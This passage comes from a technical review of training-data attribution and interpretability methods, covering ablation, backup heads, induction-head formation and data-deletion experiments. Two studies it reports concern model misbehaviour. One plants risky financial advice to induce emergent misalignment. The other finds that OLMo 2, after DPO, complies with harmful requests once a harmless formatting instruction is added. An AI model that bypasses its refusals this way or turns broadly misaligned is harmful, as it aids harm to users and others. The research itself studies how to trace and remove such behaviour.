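where $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}=-\log p$ is the usual loss and $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{nlo}}=-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the negative log-odds. Once the model is confident of a fact, $1-p$ is close to zero, and the tokens that state the fact get almost no score. Using the log-odds and averaging only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised one simple gradient method's recall from 0.01 to 1.00, in a setting with 50 documents per fact.

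The same factor suggests that pre-emption can happen during training. Once the early copies have made the fact likely under the model, later copies hardly change the parameters. If we delete the early copies, the model learns the fact from the later ones instead. Here, holding a witness fixed would mean replaying the small updates that the later copies actually produced.

Adding up the scores of single examples can also badly misjudge a group, as it did for the model that averages five 9s and five 1s. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a second term to the usual sum. For a group $S$ and an output measure $f$,

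$$\hat{\mathcal I}(S)=\frac1N\nabla f^\top u_S+\frac1{2N^2}\,u_S^\top H_f\,u_S,$$

where $u_S$ is the sum of the parameter shifts $H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$ for the examples in $S$, and $H_f$ is the curvature of $f$. The new term is large when the examples push the model in similar directions. On six combinations of dataset and model, it predicted the ranking of retraining effects substantially better than the sum did.

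However, the term corrects only for curvature in the output measure. In the averaging example, the measure is the prediction itself, which has no curvature, so the term is zero and doesn't improve the forecast.

Avoiding near-duplicates can make a removal test worse. Tailor and colleagues would ideally score a set by how much less certain the prediction becomes without it. That is hard to optimise, so in practice they measure how much the set would reduce uncertainty on its own. Once the set includes one copy of a fact, a second copy adds little. The resulting list is less repetitive, but deleting the examples on it can leave other copies in the training set.

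### Repeated cues in an input

Inputs contain redundant cues as well, and methods that delete random subsets can find some of them. Suppose an input has $k$ cues, each enough to maintain the output, and the output falls by $D$ only when all of them are missing. A method deletes each cue with probability $q$ and fits a linear model to the results. One cue then makes a difference only when the other $k-1$ are missing, so its score is

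$$D\,q^{\,k-1}.$$

ContextCite deletes each sentence half the time. If $D$ is 6, two redundant sentences score 3 each, although deleting either one alone would have no effect. With five such sentences, each scores 0.375, which the method's penalty on small weights might reduce to zero. By the same formula, COAR, which ablates 5% of the components at a time, would give two redundant components about 0.3 each. So these methods can find a pair of redundant causes but can easily miss a larger group.

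### Components that compensate for an ablated one

Researchers first described this kind of compensation in GPT-2 small's circuit for the sentences about Mary and John. Three attention heads, called name movers, contribute heavily to the model's prediction of the right name. Ablating them makes eight backup heads contribute more. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported a similar pattern between whole attention layers when a model recalls a fact, and asked whether the layer responsible for the output is the one that had the effect in the intact network or the one that compensates. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, it is the first layer if the compensating layer was inactive in the original run.

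*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that, for many heads in several model families, later layers compensate when the head is ablated. The compensation was usually incomplete, so ablating a head still had a small but noticeable effect, which a test with random controls might detect. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as pre-emption and says that ablation would find the active cause but not its backup, but this holds only when the compensation is incomplete.

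*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the name movers' effect the backups hide. Ablating the three name movers lowered the average margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate ablations added together. Ablating the name movers while freezing the backups at their original activity lowered the margin by a further 0.57. Freezing the backups is a witness test, and it shows that plain ablation revealed only about a third of the name movers' effect.

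One way to find backups is to rank heads by how much each one's ablation effect grows after the name movers are removed. This ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best attribution method applied to the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads instead, at similar depths and with similar damage, lowered the figure to 40%. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage their removal does. The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. The ranking agreed with the freezing test in eleven of twelve further cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

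### Backup or counterweight

Compensation can occur without a backup switching on. A later component may already have been opposing the ablated one, and the ablation may have ended that opposition. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this explains much of what researchers have called self-repair.

They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, in pairs that differed in a single fact. They found one or two neurons in each model that carried about half of the verdict, changed those neurons' activity by degrees, and measured how later components responded. If a neuron has activity $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m=(a+a')/2$ and difference $\Delta=a'-a$, then replacing its activity with $v$ gives a dose of

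$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. Between −1 and 1, a later component's contribution to the verdict was nearly linear in the dose λ, $E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$. A backup that switches on past some threshold would produce a bend instead. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those, 52 had a negative slope, so they contributed more as the original signal weakened. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well.

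The formula shows how the choice of replacement affects the apparent compensation. The invented head in the ablation section output 5 for a low rating and 1 for a high one. Mean ablation set its output to 4.2, a dose of 0.6, and the matched patch set it to 1, a dose of −1. A later component with a slope of −0.4 would seem to compensate by 0.16 under mean ablation and by 0.8 under the matched patch. Zero ablation would give a dose of −1.5, which is outside the range where the line is known to hold.

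A small effect from ablating a head should be interpreted differently depending on whether another component is a backup or a counterweight. If the head has a backup that was inactive in the original run, the original margin did depend on the head, and ablation understates that dependence. If a later component was already cancelling most of what the head added, the head's net contribution was small in the original run too, and ablation measures it correctly.

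Freezing the later component makes the margin fall further in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. It is better to check what the later component did in the intact run. One counterweight's contribution in Gemma-2-9B went from −2.1 to +3.9 as Ahmad and colleagues weakened and then reversed the signal, so it had clearly been opposing the verdict. A negative slope alone doesn't establish this, because Gong and colleagues' backups, which contributed +0.57 before any ablation and more afterwards, would also give one. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in that circuit follow the line, all with negative slopes. They accept that a component inactive until an ablation would be a true exception, and that they tested only one kind of task in the larger models.

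### Filtering the fine-tuning data of OLMo 3

Redundancy in training data can be much harder to identify than eight backup heads. In a 2026 Alignment Forum post, Rosser and Lee tried to remove behaviours from OLMo 3, an open language model, by deleting the fine-tuning documents that seemed responsible. They applied the removal test to broad behaviours rather than single predictions.

They started from the 7-billion-parameter model as it stood after mid-training, a stage that concentrates on maths, code, instructions and reasoning. They fine-tuned it on 25,000 documents with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters. They then chose seven behaviours that had become more common:

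- using bold and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning liberal
- answering in ways friendly to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

They scored each behaviour on 100 questions. They ranked the documents with EK-FAC, with a language model as a judge, with a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations), and with methods that compare how fine-tuning changed those activations. They then deleted the top 10% or 25% of documents, retrained the model, and compared the result with that of deleting the same number at random.

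For most behaviours except refusal, targeted deletion generally did no better than random deletion. The probe also seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but that retrained model scored like the mid-trained one on every other behaviour too, so the run had probably failed to turn it into an assistant. For presenting both sides, Rosser and Lee also deleted documents in stages using the judge's ranking, but this never did better than random deletion.

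The result for validating feelings is the most surprising. Only about 0.2% of the documents, around 50, combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", yet deleting 2,500 highly ranked documents didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less. The rankings may have missed some of the 50, for example because the judge was instructed to ignore a document's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference. Finding all 50 with a text search and deleting them would test their effect more directly.

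Rosser and Lee planted a known cause to check that their methods could work at all. They mixed 6,000 documents of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. Fine-tuning on the risky advice can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They then used each method to delete 6,000 documents.

| Documents deleted by | Harmful documents deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
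|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |
| Known source | 6,000 | 0.00% |

The attribution methods reduced the rate of misalignment to between 12.15% and 0%, so a general failure of the methods doesn't explain the main result. But this was an easier test, because half of the data came from one harmful source and the researchers deleted half of the data. Even so, the cause was partly redundant. Deleting documents at random removed half of the harmful ones but left three quarters of the misalignment. EK-FAC removed more harmful documents than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment.

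Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations for the failed filtering. Fine-tuning may teach the behaviours through faint signals spread across nearly all the documents, or the mid-trained model may already have the behaviours as part of an assistant persona that almost any fine-tuning brings out. In the first case, the named documents are a small part of a very redundant cause. In the second, they may have no special role, and much of the cause lies in earlier training.

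Some of their results favour the second explanation. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone, or on reasoning problems alone, also produced most of the behaviours. Starting the mid-trained model's response with "Okay" moved it towards the fine-tuned model's behaviour without further training. When they fine-tuned a version from before mid-training, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings. But coding documents could also contain faint signals, and Rosser and Lee say confirming their view would take further work.

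Rosser and Lee also tried changing documents instead of deleting them. When they stripped the bold markers from the training data, the retrained model used bold in as many answers as before. The result is uncertain, but if it holds, it is strong evidence against a simple link from bold text in training to bold text in answers. A commenter who attempted a quick partial replication found that removing bold from the training data did reduce bold in answers when it covered the right data, not only the coding data. The commenter also measured bold in 69% of the starting model's answers, compared with Rosser and Lee's 29%, and warned that the replication could have subtle errors.

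### Removing groups

Removing every member of a redundant group is the most direct remedy, but it is easy to misuse, because nearly any prediction will change if a researcher deletes enough data, text or components. Suppose the harsh verdict alone produced the label and the rating had no influence. Deleting both would still remove the label, and a careless researcher could conclude that the rating was a redundant cause.

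The third Halpern–Pearl condition excludes unnecessary members from a cause. Deleting the verdict alone also removes the label, so the verdict and rating together are not the smallest set that does so, and there is no basis for including the rating in the cause. Every member of a proposed group should pass this check. As usual, the group should also be defined in advance and compared with random groups of the same size.

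The excuse that an unnamed backup took over is harder to refute. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for such a backup in four models. In each, the study removed a circuit that reproduced most of the model's behaviour, then repeated the search on what remained. The best circuits it then found reproduced almost none of the behaviour. The study notes that a backup could still exist if it were spread over many connections or required a different search to find. This possibility limits the negative result but isn't evidence for a backup. Anyone who defends an explanation by appealing to a backup has to name it and show what happens when it is removed.

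### Supplying the cause

A sufficiency test avoids the problem of backups because it adds the cause where it was absent. Mueller recommends combining such tests with ablation, and *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) explains why. Removing activity can't recover all the causes in a set of alternatives, and restoring activity can't recover all the causes in a set that only work together.

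But showing that a cause can produce an output doesn't show that it did. Billy's rock could have broken the bottle too. A silent backup passes a sufficiency test even though it contributed nothing to the original output.

Rosser and Lee's study shows why the test also needs a control. Training on documents about ethics might well produce a model that cites ethical frameworks, but training on documents about coding did too, so that result would be weak evidence that the ethics documents have a particular effect. Refusal is a more convincing case, because training on coding problems alone didn't increase it but adding the documents ranked highest for refusal did. Together with the successful deletion, this is good evidence that those documents contributed to refusal.

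### Measuring interactions

For two causes with separate effects $E_A$ and $E_B$ and a joint effect $E_{AB}$, the interaction is

$$I_{AB}=E_{AB}-E_A-E_B.$$

In the opening example, the interaction is $-2.0-0-0=-2.0$. If there are three causes and each is sufficient on its own, removing any two changes nothing, so every pairwise interaction is zero. We have to remove all three to detect them. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

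Fitted models can reduce the number of combinations to test. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) uses one to predict the effects of removing groups of training data together. In a test with 12 groups and 160 observations, the model's average precision in identifying interacting triples was about 0.76, versus about 0.32 for a standard regression that included three-way terms. With 64 observations or fewer, the regression did better.

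Two causes can show a large interaction without being redundant. Suppose each adds 2.5 to a margin of 5.0 and they don't interact on that scale. Removing one lowers the label's probability from 0.993 to 0.924, and removing both lowers it to 0.5. On the probability scale, the joint effect is −0.493 but the separate effects add up to only −0.138, which looks like strong redundancy. Ablating both causes can also push a model into an abnormal state that neither ablation produces alone. Among thousands of pairs, some will show large interactions by chance, so the largest one needs a fresh test.

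The problem also affects ordinary patching. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the effect of patching one component includes its interactions with others. In the Mary and John circuit, these interactions hid some components and exaggerated the importance of others. They also find that attempts to eliminate the interactions fail in predictable ways, so reporting the separate and joint effects is safer than looking for one corrected score.

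### Telling redundancy from error

In this example, the explanation names A, A has failed its removal test, and someone proposes B as the reason. The invented numbers below show how the margin would change from a starting value of 2.0. In the counterweight case, A adds 2.5, B subtracts 1.5, and the rest of the model adds 1.0.

| What is true | Remove A | Remove A, freeze B | Remove B | Remove both | Remove both, then restore A |
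|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are both active, and each is enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| A is active and B is a silent backup | 0 | −2.0 | 0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| B is a counterweight to A | −1.0 | −2.5 | +1.5 | −1.0 | +1.5 |
| B is the only cause | 0 | 0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Neither is a cause | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing A gives the same result in four of the five cases, but those four differ in the other columns. If A is the silent backup and B is active, the second row changes in one place. Removing A while B is frozen has no effect, while removing B with A frozen lowers the margin by 2.0. Freezing has no direct equivalent for parts of an input, because deleting one word doesn't change another. The researcher would have to freeze the components that process each word.

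When the named cause is training data, each column requires its own set of retrained models, and variation between random seeds can hide a small effect in any column. Removing the data may also only delay a mechanism's formation, which a researcher who measures only at the end of training can mistake for redundancy.

If removing both the rating and the verdict changes nothing, these tests don't support the explanation, however plausible a third cause may seem. If the results match the first row, the accurate explanation is that the rating and the verdict were each enough to produce the label. This explanation predicts that the label will stay the same if either is removed but change if both are. The rating contributed, but it is wrong to claim that "the review was negative because of the rating".

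## Whether removing training data removes the mechanism

To test whether training data caused a component to form, we have to follow the component through training, because removing the data may only delay it. Suppose an attention head forms at step 1,500 of a training run, but at step 1,800 when the examples an explanation names are deleted. A researcher who compares the two models at step 1,600 will conclude that the examples caused the head. By step 3,000 both models have the head, so the examples will seem to have had nothing to do with it. We also have to decide which component in the retrained model corresponds to the original one.

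### Scoring training data by its effect on one head

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* introduces a method of the same name, MDA, that ranks training examples by how much they contributed to a component's function. It changes the influence function described earlier in two ways. It uses only the component's own parameters, $\theta_C$, and it replaces the loss or margin with a probe $f$, a measure of how well the component does its job. The score of training example $z$ is

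$$\mathcal I(z)=-\nabla_{\theta_C} f^{\top}\,H_C^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_C}\ell_z,$$

where $\ell_z$ is the loss on the example and $H_C$ is the curvature of the training loss for those parameters, which EK-FAC approximates. A positive score forecasts that giving the example more weight would strengthen the component's function.

The experiments cover two kinds of attention head that work together. A previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it. An induction head uses that information to continue repeated text. If "Mary Smith" has appeared once and "Mary" appears again, the induction head raises the probability of "Smith".

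The probe for a previous-token head is its average attention to the preceding token in random sequences. For an induction head, the researchers repeat sequences of random tokens and measure how far the head's output directly raises the score of the right next token:

$$f=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_t r_t^{(m)}\cdot u_{y_t},$$

where $M$ is the number of sequences, $r_t^{(m)}$ is what the head adds to the residual stream at position $t$ of sequence $m$, and $u_{y_t}$ is the direction that raises the score of the correct token $y_t$. With random tokens, the head can't score well by having memorised common phrases.

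Calculating influence using only one head's parameters takes less computation, but it leaves out indirect effects. Suppose $f=ab$, where $a$ is the strength of a previous-token head and $b$ is the strength of the induction head that depends on it. A training example that only increases $a$ has no gradient with respect to $b$, so its score for the induction head is zero, even though it raises $f$ whenever $b$ is positive. The researchers acknowledge this limit, but chose not to add up influence along the whole path because they could not then separate the two heads' contributions.

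### Deleting and duplicating the highest-ranked data

The researchers tested the rankings by retraining four Pythia models, which are open language models, with 14 to 160 million parameters. For each head, they ranked only the data from the period in which it formed. For the 14M model's induction head, this was 1,024,000 samples from steps 1,000 to 1,999, and they selected the top 100,000. In one set of runs they masked the gradients of the selected samples, and in another they inserted extra copies of them. The seed, settings and data order followed the original Pythia runs.

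They describe the selected samples as at most 10% of the data, but this counts only data from the training period they analysed, not all the training data. For the 160M model's induction head, they deleted 80,000 of 819,200 samples (about 10%) and duplicated 100,000 (about 12%).

They tracked each induction head with a prefix-matching score, the average attention from a token in a repeated passage to the token that came after its earlier occurrence. Deleting the selected samples weakened the heads or made them form later, and duplicating those samples made the heads form earlier. Deleting random samples had a negligible effect, and duplicating random samples sped up formation less than duplicating the selected ones. The same pattern held for previous-token heads.

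Two further checks support the result. The highest-ranked samples were full of repetition, such as XML, LaTeX and strings like "AczgAczgAczg", so MDA might only have found repeated text. The researchers built a stricter control with the same repeated two- and three-token sequences, also matched for subject area and entropy (a measure of how unpredictable the text is). It still strengthened the induction head less than MDA's selection did. They also ablated the 14M model's head on a copying task at different points in training. The resulting fall in the correct token's score ranked the deletion, duplication and control runs in the same order as the prefix-matching score, so the head was helping the model copy as well as attending to the right place.

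The clearest effect sizes come from a related experiment that added artificial samples modelled on the top-ranked ones. At the end of the analysed period, the head's score in the 14M model was 0.485 with the added samples and 0.432 without them. In the 160M model, the scores were 0.558 and 0.508. The 160M model benefited more from patterns found in the 14M model's data than from patterns in its own data, which raised the score only to 0.521. This suggests that the useful property is a general kind of repetition rather than a set of documents that one model needed.

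Different random seeds gave similar rankings, but the researchers don't report how many seeds they used for retraining. They also applied MDA to OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, where the top samples included tables, repeated templates and code. They only inspected those samples and did not retrain either model, so the causal evidence only covers models with up to 160 million parameters.

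### Delay, prevention and replacement

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* describes the deleted samples as necessary for the heads to develop, but it also reports that models trained with samples deleted or duplicated eventually reached similar head scores. The samples affected how soon the heads formed, but the rest of the data was enough to form them. It is therefore more accurate to say that these examples made the head form earlier than that they caused it. The deleted samples resemble Suzy's rock in the previous section, and the rest of the data resembles Billy's, which was close behind.

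A simple model shows why deleting the top-ranked samples would cause only a delay. Suppose a head forms once training has supplied a fixed amount of useful signal, and the data supply it at a constant rate. If the head normally forms after $T$ steps and we delete a share $s$ of the signal throughout training, it forms after

$$T'=\frac{T}{1-s}.$$

In the Pythia models, the top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence. Deleting half of the signal would double the time the head takes to form, and only deleting all of it would prevent the head from forming.

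Two findings fit this model. High-influence samples appeared at a steady rate, with no burst when the head formed. When the researchers replaced the high-influence samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with similar ones from earlier or later in training, the replacements also worked better than random samples.

A third finding provides weaker support than it seems to. The induction score still rose noticeably when the researchers masked a random 95% of samples. If each update averages over the remaining samples, masking makes the update noisier but leaves its average direction unchanged. The result shows that the head's formation doesn't depend on particular samples, but not that the head could form with a twentieth of the signal.

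Preventing a mechanism from forming probably requires removing nearly every instance of the pattern that teaches it. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) estimated how strongly each token in the training text affected the induction circuit of a language model with 3 million parameters, then gave the tokens that promoted it most a weight of zero in the loss. Across four seeds, this almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, even though training continued well past the point where they normally appear. When the same tokens were given four times their normal weight, the models often had three induction heads, compared with one or two in models trained normally.

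Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, used a simpler rule on a model with 1 billion parameters. They masked the loss on the 31.7% of tokens that the model could have predicted by copying from an earlier repetition. The repeated text stayed in the model's input, but the model was not directly trained to copy it. At step 5,000, it correctly continued 13.3% of repeated random sequences, compared with 93.7% for a normal model and 93.5% for one with the same number of positions masked at random. Only one of its 128 heads had a prefix-matching score above 80% at any point in training, compared with 12 in the normal model.

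Even this masking partly just delayed copying. At step 5,000, the masked model's copying accuracy was 86% below the normal model's, but by step 19,900 the gap had narrowed to 66%. Some signal for copying remained because many tokens have near-duplicates, such as "National" with and without a space before it. When Şahin and colleagues also masked positions that the model could predict from similar tokens, the final gap was 89%. Anyone who claims that removing data prevented a mechanism should therefore report how long training continued afterwards.

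Changing the data can also replace one mechanism with another that gives the same outputs on the training data. Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to recognise correctly nested parentheses. Their training set had no strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are not correctly nested. A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by checking only that the numbers were equal.

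The researchers trained 100 models on each of three datasets and tested them on the missing strings. A model that checks nesting rejects these strings, while one that counts accepts them. With the original data, average accuracy was 0.310, because most models counted. After the researchers added strings that were nearly nested, all 100 models counted, and accuracy fell to 0.004. When they instead added strings with nearly equal counts, accuracy rose to 0.497. Both rules classify all the added strings the same way, so comparing outputs on the training data would not have shown the change. The margin of a single prediction can therefore stay the same after retraining even if a different mechanism now produces it.

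### The change in in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to improve its predictions using earlier parts of the same text. Induction heads appear at about the same time as a sudden improvement in this ability, which led to the hypothesis that they are its basis. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) compared a model's loss at different positions in a text. The Pythia experiments used a score of this kind:

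$$\text{score}=\mathcal L_{500}-\text{average}(\mathcal L_{0},\dots,\mathcal L_{50}),$$

where $\mathcal L_{500}$ is the loss on the 500th token. A more negative score means that the model benefits more from the earlier text. Deleting the samples that MDA ranked highest for the induction head made this score worse, and duplicating them improved it. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* presents this as direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning.

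Şahin and colleagues give good reasons for a narrower conclusion. Text contains so much repetition that this kind of score mostly measures copying. They also tested 34 tasks in which the model must infer a rule and produce a new answer, such as answering "Cairo" for Egypt after seeing Greece paired with Athens and China with Beijing. The model with much weaker copying averaged 19.5% on these tasks, and the normal model averaged 20.6%. When they removed examples that happened to contain the right answer, the model with weaker copying scored 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%.

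The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because the Pythia models are much smaller and may depend more on copying. But the Pythia result shows only that the data that makes induction heads form sooner also helps a model use repeated text. That data could have improved the heads and the score separately.

### Which head counts as the same one

So far we have assumed that we can find the head again after retraining. We can't rely on its position if the models were trained from different seeds, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Their outputs are added together, so swapping all the parameters of two heads in the same layer leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

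The table shows how much the positions of attention heads vary between training seeds for the 3-million-parameter model that Wang and Murfet used. *Structural Inference* (2025) lists the heads in the original model's induction circuit, and *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) lists those in three models trained from other seeds. The notation 1:6 means head 6 in layer 1, and a current-token head attends from each token to that same token.

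| Training run | Current-token head | Previous-token heads | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0:5 | 0:1, 0:4 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| Second seed | 0:6 | 0:1 | 1:0 |
| Third seed | 0:2 | 0:4 | 1:6 |
| Fourth seed | 0:6 | 0:0, 0:3 | 1:1, 1:3 |

All four models developed the three kinds of head, but at different positions and in different numbers. Someone who looked only at head 1:6 would conclude that two of the models had no induction head.

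Fixing the seed makes positions easier to compare, but a function can still move to another head. In the 14M Pythia model, changing the data altered each head's induction score by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction. In the 160M model, one head's score fell by 0.26 and it stopped acting as an induction head, while other heads became stronger. The intervention therefore removed the mechanism if we identify it by position, but moved at least part of it if we identify it by function. The induction score measures only attention, so we would have to measure the heads' effects on the output to find out whether copying got worse.

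Suppose a researcher tests a combined explanation by deleting the 300 training reviews that contain "3/10" and retraining the classifier with the original seed. In both the original and retrained models, they measure how much each of two heads attends to the rating. They also patch in each head's activity from a version of the review without the rating, and record the change in margin.

| Head | Attention to rating, original | Change in margin, original | Attention to rating, retrained | Change in margin, retrained |
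|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.80 | −0.9 | 0.10 | −0.1 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.0 | 0.75 | −0.8 |

If the mechanism is identified **by position**, the training reviews were responsible for it, because head 3 no longer carries the rating's effect. The earlier worked example tested the link from data to component by repeating the patch on the same head and predicting a change between −0.2 and 0.2, and head 3 passes that test. But the example also predicted that deleting "3/10" from the review would hardly change the retrained model's margin. That prediction would probably fail here, because head 7 now carries the effect.

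Judged **by function**, the mechanism survived in head 7, which now attends to the rating, though attention alone is not enough to establish this. In the model trained with little signal for copying, Şahin and colleagues found that six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the probability of the token they should have copied, compared with two of the top ten in the normal model. Head 7 could similarly attend to the rating but push the margin the other way.

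In normal training, a head's induction attention tends to correlate with its effect on the task. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) compared 40 heads from models trained with five seeds. Heads with stronger induction attention did better at the task when the researchers ablated all the other heads in their layer.

The mechanism also survived in head 7 when judged by its **effect on the output**, since patching that head lowers the margin by 0.8. As in the earlier worked example, the test has to use a patch, because the result of a plain ablation would also include the head's response to the rest of the review. The effect could also have spread across four heads, each contributing −0.2. None of them would stand out alone, so the researcher should also patch the likely heads together.

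The right criterion depends on the claim. If the claim is that the reviews made head 3 respond to ratings, position is an appropriate criterion, provided that both runs started from the same parameters. The data in the table would support this claim. If the claim is that the reviews taught the model to use ratings, the researcher has to search every head for both the function and its effect. The same data would count against this claim, since the model learned to use ratings without those reviews.

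### What a fixed seed and data order make possible

If the researcher masks the named examples and keeps the starting parameters, batches and random choices the same, the original and retrained models are identical until the first masked example. Every later difference therefore results from the masking. This shared training history is also why it makes sense to compare head 3 in one model with head 3 in the other.

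The test needs random deletions with the same seed, because a change after the targeted deletion doesn't by itself show that the content of the deleted examples mattered. If the function moves from head 3 to head 7 in 8 of 20 random deletions, the same move after the targeted deletion is weak evidence that removing the rated reviews caused it. The negligible effect of random deletion in the Pythia experiments is therefore important evidence.

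Using a fixed seed also doesn't show how the data would affect training from another starting point. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) studied a transformer with three layers and one head per layer. Any two of the heads can form an induction circuit, so three circuits compete during training. The starting parameters influenced which circuit formed, but the outcome was hard to predict. If two circuits are nearly tied, deleting a few examples might change which one forms without affecting whether the model learns to copy.

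Some heads seem to have an advantage before training begins. Şahin and colleagues patched the output of a partly trained model's layer with previous-token heads into the untrained model. This raised the highest prefix-matching score from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were among the top five at the end of normal training. The normal and masked models started from the same parameters, and two of the masked model's top three heads also responded to the patch. So when the same head reappears after retraining, the starting parameters may explain it as much as the data does.

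When induction heads form may vary less between seeds than where they form. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that batch size and context length largely predict when the heads appear. In the six settings it repeated with three seeds, the timing varied little. A researcher could therefore measure a delay by recording when any head first passes a fixed score, without matching individual heads across runs.

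### From a changed head to one prediction

The Pythia experiments measured the heads' average behaviour on artificial sequences, so they don't explain any particular output. Suppose deleting some training data lowers an induction head's average score from 0.50 to 0.35. That head may still have contributed nothing to the prediction we want to explain, either because the text contains no repetition or because another head did the copying.

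MDA can use any differentiable probe, so a researcher could replace the average with the head's direct contribution to one margin. For the review $x$, this is

$$f=r(x)\cdot(u_{\text{neg}}-u_{\text{pos}}),$$

where $r(x)$ is the head's output at the position from which the classifier reads its label, and $u_{\text{neg}}$ and $u_{\text{pos}}$ are the directions that raise the two labels' scores. The training examples ranked highest would then be those forecast to have increased the head's support for "negative" on this review. The ranking would still leave out indirect effects through other components, and the researcher would still have to delete the examples and retrain. A single margin also varies more between runs than an average over many sequences, so the test would need more seeds or carefully matched random deletions.

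Timing can also cause a problem, because most predictions that need explaining come from a finished model, but MDA analyses the data from when the head formed. In Şahin and colleagues' normal model, many heads reached high prefix-matching scores early in training and then lost some of that behaviour. The data that first made a head copy may therefore have little to do with what it contributes at the end. The researcher should measure the head on the original input in the finished model, and again in a model retrained to the same final step.

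The head's contribution to this margin and the margin itself could both fall after the deletion even if the deleted data affected the margin mainly through other components. The change in the head would then be a side effect.

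## Using an internal direction to find the responsible training data

In the experiments on induction heads, researchers started from a known component and looked for the training data that had shaped it. For most behaviours, nobody knows which component to start from. Researchers can instead find a direction in the model's activations that accompanies the behaviour, rank the training examples by how well they match it, delete or change the top ones, and retrain to test whether the behaviour changes. However, a direction can pick out the right examples without helping to produce the output, so a successful test is better evidence about the data than about the model's internals.

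### Matching training pairs to a change in behaviour

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) applies this approach to direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each DPO training example has a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected response, and training makes the accepted response more probable relative to the rejected one. The paper compares the model before DPO, $M_0$, with the model after DPO, $M_1$.

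Suppose $M_0$ answers prompt $p$ with $r_0$ and $M_1$ answers it with $r_1$. They run both responses through $M_0$, average the residual stream at one layer over the tokens of each response, and subtract. They do the same for the accepted response $r_d^+$ and the rejected response $r_d^-$ of each training pair $d$:

$$v_{\text{behaviour}}=\bar a(p,r_1)-\bar a(p,r_0),\qquad v_d=\bar a(p_d,r_d^+)-\bar a(p_d,r_d^-).$$

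The pair's score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\text{score}(d)=\frac{v_{\text{behaviour}}\cdot v_d}{\lVert v_{\text{behaviour}}\rVert\,\lVert v_d\rVert}.$$

A score near 1 means the accepted response differs from the rejected one in the same way that the new behaviour differs from the old, while a score near −1 means the pair favours the old behaviour. The cosine ignores the size of the difference, so a pair whose responses barely differ can score as highly as one whose responses differ greatly.

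### Retraining OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri tested the score on OLMo 2 7B, an open language model whose developers released its training data and the checkpoint from before DPO. After DPO, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless formatting instruction. It still refused the same requests without the instruction, and before DPO it had refused both versions.

To build the direction, they had another model write 8,000 prompts and kept the 150 that produced a harmful response only when DPO and a formatting instruction were combined. They then averaged the behaviour vectors for these 150 prompts at layer 20. Adding this average to the pre-DPO model's activations raised its rate of harmful responses from 0% to 29% with the formatting instruction, but had little effect without it.

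They then ranked all 378,341 training pairs, deleted the top-ranked pairs in some runs and switched their accepted and rejected labels in others, and repeated DPO from the earlier checkpoint. They measured the rate of harmful responses on 120 prompts from real users, with 100 responses to each, so the results describe behaviour over many prompts rather than a single prediction. With no change to the data, the rate was 7.6%. The table gives the rate after each change, in percent.

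| Ranking method | Delete 3,000 | Delete 12,000 | Delete 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| LESS (gradient similarity) | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
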